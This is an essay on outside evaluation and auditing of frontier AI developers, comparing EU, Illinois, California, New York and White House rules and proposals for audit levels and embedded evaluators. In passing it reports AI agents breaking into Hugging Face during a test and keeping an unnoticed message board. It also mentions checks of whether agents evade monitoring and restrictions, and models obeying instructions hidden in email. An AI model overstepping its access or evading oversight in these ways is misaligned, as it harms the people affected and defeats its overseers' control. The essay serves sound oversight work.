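The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) describes how developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) can meet the EU AI Act's requirements for models that might cause very large-scale harm. Companies don't have to sign it. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), they can show compliance with the Act in other ways, and the Commission has been able to enforce the Act against them since August 2, 2026.

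California's *Senate Bill 53* (2025) and New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect in January 2027, require large developers to publish their approach to using outsiders to assess catastrophic risks. Developers must also report how far outsiders were involved with each new model. Neither state requires an independent audit, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine points out in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Earlier drafts of the New York law did, but legislators dropped the requirement, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Illinois included an audit requirement in its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which became law in July 2026.

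The White House accord is voluntary. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31. The companies have not set a deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

| | Who chooses the outsider | Who pays | Access | Who publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
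| EU Code | The developer | No rule, but the evaluator must not depend on the developer financially | Adequate access to the model, including versions with few safeguards where appropriate | The evaluator controls publication of its findings, within confidentiality agreements |
| Illinois | The developer | The developer, which can't tie the fee to the result | All materials reasonably necessary, under security rules the developer may set | The developer, with redactions, within 30 days |
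| California and New York | The developer, if it uses one | No rule | No rule | The developer reports how far outsiders were involved |
| White House accord | The company | The company, which hires the auditor | No terms among the published deadlines | No terms among the published deadlines |

Under every rule in the table, developers choose their own evaluators, as factories in Gujarat chose their own auditors before the experiment there. None of the rules requires evaluators to be assigned to developers or paid from a common fund.

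The EU Code allows some checking of developers' results. Developers must give the Commission's AI Office at least five randomly chosen samples from each relevant test, and more if it asks. Five are too few to reliably reveal occasional mistakes. If a developer had misjudged 2% of its results, five samples would include a misjudged one only about 10% of the time.

### The European exceptions

Under Appendix 3.5 of the Code, developers arrange outside evaluations in addition to their own. The evaluators need expertise in the risk and experience in testing models. They should get computing power, engineering support and enough time, and the Code describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Developers may not store or analyse the evaluators' tests without permission, which makes it harder for a developer to adjust its next model to those tests.

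A developer can skip the outside evaluation if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The developer makes this comparison itself, although it has to justify the result to the AI Office. A developer that overestimates its new model's safety could therefore conclude that the model needs no outside evaluation.

A developer may also go ahead without outside evaluators if it searched for them early and failed to appoint anyone qualified. The Code suggests searching through a public call open for 20 business days. The developer then has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, but it judges for itself how much to allow. People who try to correct for their own bias tend to correct too little, as the advisers in Moore and colleagues' experiment did.

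The Code protects outside evaluators better after release. Developers have to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, again with an exception for "similarly safe or safer" models. They can't retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and they normally can't delay publication for more than 30 business days. An evaluator who finds a serious fault can therefore publish it even if the developer objects, but by then customers may have been using the model for months.

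Under the Code's strict definition of independence, an evaluator must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer, and must be free of its control in reaching conclusions. The definition does not specify how large a fee creates financial dependence. One contract with an AI company might be trivial for a big accounting firm but could pay half the salaries at an organisation with ten employees.

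### What an Illinois auditor would check

The Illinois law covers developers that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model and had revenues above $500 million in the previous year, including those of affiliated companies. Each must write, publish and follow a safety framework on ten topics, such as how it identifies dangerous capabilities and responds to incidents. Every year an auditor will examine whether the developer complied. The auditor will also assess the developer's internal controls, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

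The law leaves most of the framework's content to the developer, so a company could make its audit easier to pass by making vaguer promises. If the refund shop had promised only to "test the agent before launch", an auditor could confirm that it ran 300 test conversations and give it a clean report, even though none of those conversations involved a gift card.

An Illinois auditor could go somewhat further, because the same part of the law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But it exempts statements that were made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances, so a developer that sincerely overestimates its model's safety on plausible evidence would probably not break the law. The exemption is sensible, since companies that feared a penalty for every honest mistake would write as little as possible, but it makes the law better suited to catching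 neglect and dishonesty than honest bias.

A developer that fails to have the audit done faces a penalty of up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For the smallest companies the law covers, which have $500 million in revenue, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. A bad report might cost a large company more than the penalty for skipping the audit, although skipping it would also attract attention.

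### Audits with levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for private auditors to verify developers' safety and security claims using confidential information. The auditors would examine the whole company, including how it uses models internally and how it makes safety decisions, because a model can cause harm without reaching customers. Six months after the paper was published, OpenAI's agents caused this kind of harm when they broke into Hugging Face during a test.

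Each audit would carry one of four AI Assurance Levels, so that readers know how much confidence it justifies. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on information from the company, and their conclusions mainly cover a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1, which corresponds to the best current practice, as a starting point for all frontier developers. They want the most advanced companies to soon reach level 2, where auditors would see more confidential material, rely less on the company's statements and examine more of the company's risks. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At level 4, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important.

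An evaluator who scores the refund agent's transcripts has to trust that the team left none out if the team emails them to her. If she copies them from the shop's servers herself, she no longer has to trust the team about that, and if she can also show that nobody altered the files, she has to trust even less.

But preventing deception is different from preventing error. A team that never thought of stolen gift cards isn't hiding anything, and an auditor could verify everything it said without discovering the theft. Brundage and colleagues address error separately by letting auditors choose their own measures and criteria instead of just checking the company's.

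They also want an audit's conclusions to expire automatically when an important assumption behind them stops being true. If an evaluator approved the refund agent assuming it could pay out no more than 200 euros, her approval would end when the shop raised the limit to 500. Under the Illinois law, by contrast, a report could be almost a year old before the next one is due, and the company may have released several models by then.

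To protect auditors' independence, the proposal includes mandatory disclosure of financial relationships, standard contracts that make it harder for companies to shop for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and audit firms. A separate body would supervise the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. Companies could correct factual errors in a report but not influence its conclusions. The full report would go to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, while the public might see a summary or a redacted version.

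Some of the paper's nearly 50 authors work for organisations that could benefit from more auditing. UL Solutions sells testing and certification, the AI Underwriting Company combines AI insurance with audits, and METR and Apollo Research evaluate models. The paper recommends that governments include audit requirements when they buy AI, which would create work for such organisations. The recommendation may still be right, and the paper cautions that its authors do not all endorse every claim. But the potential benefit to these organisations is a reason to discount the recommendation a little, as one would a developer's praise for its own model.

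### Evaluators inside the company

Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, propose placing outside evaluators in developers' offices with access similar to an employee's. Inspectors already work on site in nuclear power, banking and meat production. The evaluators would start with three areas:

- whether the company's monitoring catches misbehaviour by the AI agents it uses internally;
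- whether those agents can get around the restrictions on them;
- whether its models behave as intended throughout their development and use.

Evaluators would see whatever employees doing similar assessments can see. They could ask for more, and the developer would have to give a specific reason for refusing. They would work continuously instead of visiting once a year, and would publish a detailed report at least every three months. The developer would read each report first and have a narrowly defined right to remove sensitive information. The evaluators would control the rest of the text and tell readers whether any removed material was important to the conclusions.

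A senior employee would be accountable for the company's response to the findings. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company would also publish which recommendations it intends to adopt and how, and report on its progress. As the practice matures, evaluators would take particularly serious concerns to a government body if everyone else had failed to deal with them.

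With this kind of access, an evaluator at OpenAI might have seen the June 27 alert, three weeks before the company stopped its hacking tests. She could also have dismissed it, as the on-call staff did. But she would have had no test to keep running, and she would have had somewhere to take her concerns if the staff disagreed.

Nobody has yet tried the full proposal. METR's exercise at Anthropic involved one person for three weeks. When METR and Redwood Research investigated OpenAI's agents after the attack, they could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since committed to hosting embedded evaluators, and Anthropic's chief executive has promised an ongoing arrangement.

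Continuous access could weaken independence, though. Evaluators who work with the same engineers for years may absorb their assumptions and hesitate to embarrass them. Evaluation organisations would therefore need to rotate their staff, as audit firms rotate lead partners.

### Whether companies act on what outsiders find

An independent finding protects nobody if the developer ignores it. In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (Belfer Center, November 2026), Stephen Casper and three colleagues looked for public evidence that companies respond to such findings. They collected 449 reports published by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations between March 2023 and August 2026, and identified 1,120 distinct findings.

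Most of the findings did not require a response. Casper and colleagues classed 211 as adverse results about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard under developers' own published frameworks. Of the findings they checked for a company response, 179 met their criteria for significant risk. For 154 of those (86%), they found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented.

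A company counts as having responded only if it took a specific step, such as changing the model, adding a safeguard or restricting access. It must also have described the step publicly and explicitly linked it to the outsiders' finding. METR's statement that Anthropic fixed some of the weaknesses David Rein found in its monitoring would not be enough by itself, because it did not come from Anthropic.

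The study therefore doesn't show that companies ignored 86% of the serious findings. A company might fix a fault quietly so that attackers don't learn about it, or fix it without crediting the people who reported it. It might already have known about the fault, as OpenAI said of most of the weaknesses Anthropic found in its models. It could also have good reason to think the finding was wrong. If companies had privately dealt with half of the 154, they would have acted on 102 of the 179, or 57%, but the public record would still show 14%.

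That uncertainty is a problem for anyone deciding whether to rely on a model. Casper and colleagues conclude only that public evidence of consistent responses is limited, and they recommend formal procedures for responding to findings and checking the fixes. Casper also co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing* and *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, so he had argued for stronger outside scrutiny before this study appeared. The study's counts would be more convincing if researchers without a position on the question repeated the classification.

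Governments seldom acted on the findings either. The study found that 40 of the 211 adverse findings had a documented influence on policy, and only one of those cases involved binding action.

The easiest way to find out whether companies fix the problems evaluators find would be to repeat the tests. If an evaluator finds that a model gives dangerous instructions in 30 of 100 attempts, she can repeat the same 100 attempts on the next version, regardless of what the company has announced. A drop to two would suggest that the company had fixed the problem, though she should add some new attempts in case it had only blocked the old ones.

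### Should developers pay their auditors?

Illinois prohibits a developer from making an auditor's fee depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. But the developer can hire a different auditor the following year, so an auditor can gain from a lenient report even though her fee for this year's audit stays the same. If leniency raises her chance of keeping the contract from 50% to 90%, and a year's work brings her a profit of $300,000, it increases her expected profit for the next year by 0.4 × $300,000, or $120,000.

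The audit provisions also don't limit how many years an auditor may serve, and they don't expressly stop her from selling the developer other services. The accountants' ethics code is stricter on both points.

There are reasonable arguments for letting developers pay their auditors. Developers create the risk and can afford the cost, while a public fund needs a legislature to set it up. Auditors also have reputations to protect, because an insurer or a large customer has no use for a report from an auditor known to approve everything. But concern for reputation keeps auditors strict only if the people who rely on their reports care about quality. A developer that needs a report only to satisfy the law may prefer a lenient auditor.

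Brundage and colleagues say that alternatives to payment by the audited company urgently need exploring. One may be feasible in Illinois and New York, which already make large developers share the cost of administering their laws. Either state could collect audit fees in the same way and assign the auditors itself, similar to the system in Gujarat. The state would then need officials who can recognise a competent auditor, and safeguards against choosing one for political reasons.

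### Secrets and scarce evaluators

Developers have good reason to limit what evaluators can take away. A thief who copied a model's parameters could run it without safeguards, and a detailed list of weaknesses in a monitoring system would help attackers. Illinois lets developers restrict note-taking and copying and require auditors to read documents on site. But an auditor who can't keep notes will find it harder to compare this year's answers with last year's, or to defend her conclusions if the company disputes them.

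Redactions are harder to judge from outside. Illinois lets developers redact reports to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security, but they have to describe and justify what they remove. The state also receives a redacted report, so its officials may be unable to check whether a redaction protects a secret or just hides something embarrassing. The EU Code normally requires developers to give the AI Office their own safety reports without redactions. Charnock and colleagues suggest that the evaluator tell readers whether a redaction matters, which would take little effort and reveal no secrets.

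The shortage of evaluators may be the most immediate problem. The EU Code makes an exception for it, and Brundage and colleagues list quickly increasing the number of auditors without lowering quality among the most urgent challenges. The six companies in the White House accord must all find an auditor by the same date. Strict independence makes the shortage worse, because many people who know how to test these models have worked, or will soon work, for the companies that make them.

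*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, shows how small the field is. It discloses that one contributor has since joined Anthropic, another OpenAI, and a third the California office that receives companies' reports under the law. If the same few dozen people write the rules, build the models and evaluate them, they will probably overlook some of the same hazards, however honest and well informed they are.

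Relaxing the standards for independence would increase the supply of evaluators, and so would training people from other fields. An experienced bank fraud investigator who knows little about language models could learn enough to work alongside an expert in them. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting audit firms form partnerships for this purpose. Recruiting from other fields should also produce a more varied group of evaluators than hiring from the same few companies.

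### Checking documents or testing systems

Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for stronger AI regulation, argues in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that without outside verification, officials may be able to enforce the California law only in fairly egregious cases. *Trust but Verify* presents SB 53 more favourably, as a way to produce evidence for later laws, but also concludes that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models.

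A badly designed audit can be worse than none if people trust it. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, published in September 2026, warns that outside assessments could miss the most important risks or protect companies more than people. Its example is a 2021 New York City law on audits of AI hiring tools, which appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

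Testing the system itself avoids some of this, because an agent that pays a thief has failed regardless of what its documentation says. But a test of the model would not have revealed that OpenAI's staff had dismissed an alert in June, or that leaders didn't know about the agents' message board. An auditor who reads incident records and interviews staff might have found both. The two kinds of check catch different problems, yet each set of rules emphasizes one of them. The EU Code concentrates on outside tests of models, while Illinois requires an audit of compliance and lets the developer decide whether outsiders test anything.

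### What a small team can do

None of these rules would require the refund shop to have its agent evaluated. New York's law, for example, does not cover companies that only build applications on other developers' models (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). California's legislators wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies but noted that those companies' models might need further legislation later.

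The agent's likely failures are also too small for these laws to cover. All three states define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An agent that pays thieves 40 euros at a time could ruin the shop and still fall far below these thresholds.

The shop can still use the model developer's published reports, but it should check which version of the model outsiders tested and what they tested it for. A model that refuses to help with biological weapons may still obey instructions hidden in a customer's email. If the shop switches to a newer model, or the developer replaces the old one, the shop should repeat its own tests, even if the new model scores better.

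A team of three engineers can get an outside check without hiring an audit firm. A fraud investigator or an engineer from another company could spend two days trying to make the agent pay out money it shouldn't. The shop's owner, not the engineer who built the agent, should choose the evaluator and agree on a fixed fee beforehand. The evaluator should write her own list of hazards before seeing the team's, and send her findings to the owner and the team at the same time.

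Small companies that can't afford to hire a reviewer could review one another's agents. If two companies review each other, each has a reason to be lenient. With three, the first could review the second, the second the third, and the third the first, so that no company reviews its own reviewer. This would weaken the incentive to be lenient but not remove it, because all three would still know one another. Nobody appears to have tested whether such reviews find more faults.

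The team can also make the shop's safety depend less on anyone's assessment. If the payment system sends every refund back to the card or gift card that paid for the order, a thief can't turn a stolen gift card into cash, even though nobody on the team thought of that theft. Some honest customers will need an exception, such as those who have closed an account. Staff can approve these exceptions, and the shop can cap their daily total. Engineers should write these limits in ordinary code, where another programmer can check them, and keep them out of the agent's control.

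Finally, the shop should keep a dated list of every problem that an evaluator, a customer or the bank reports, along with the team's response and the result of testing the fix. The list takes minutes to maintain, and the next evaluator could use it to see whether the team acts on reported problems. Casper and colleagues could not establish this for most of the serious findings about the world's largest AI developers.
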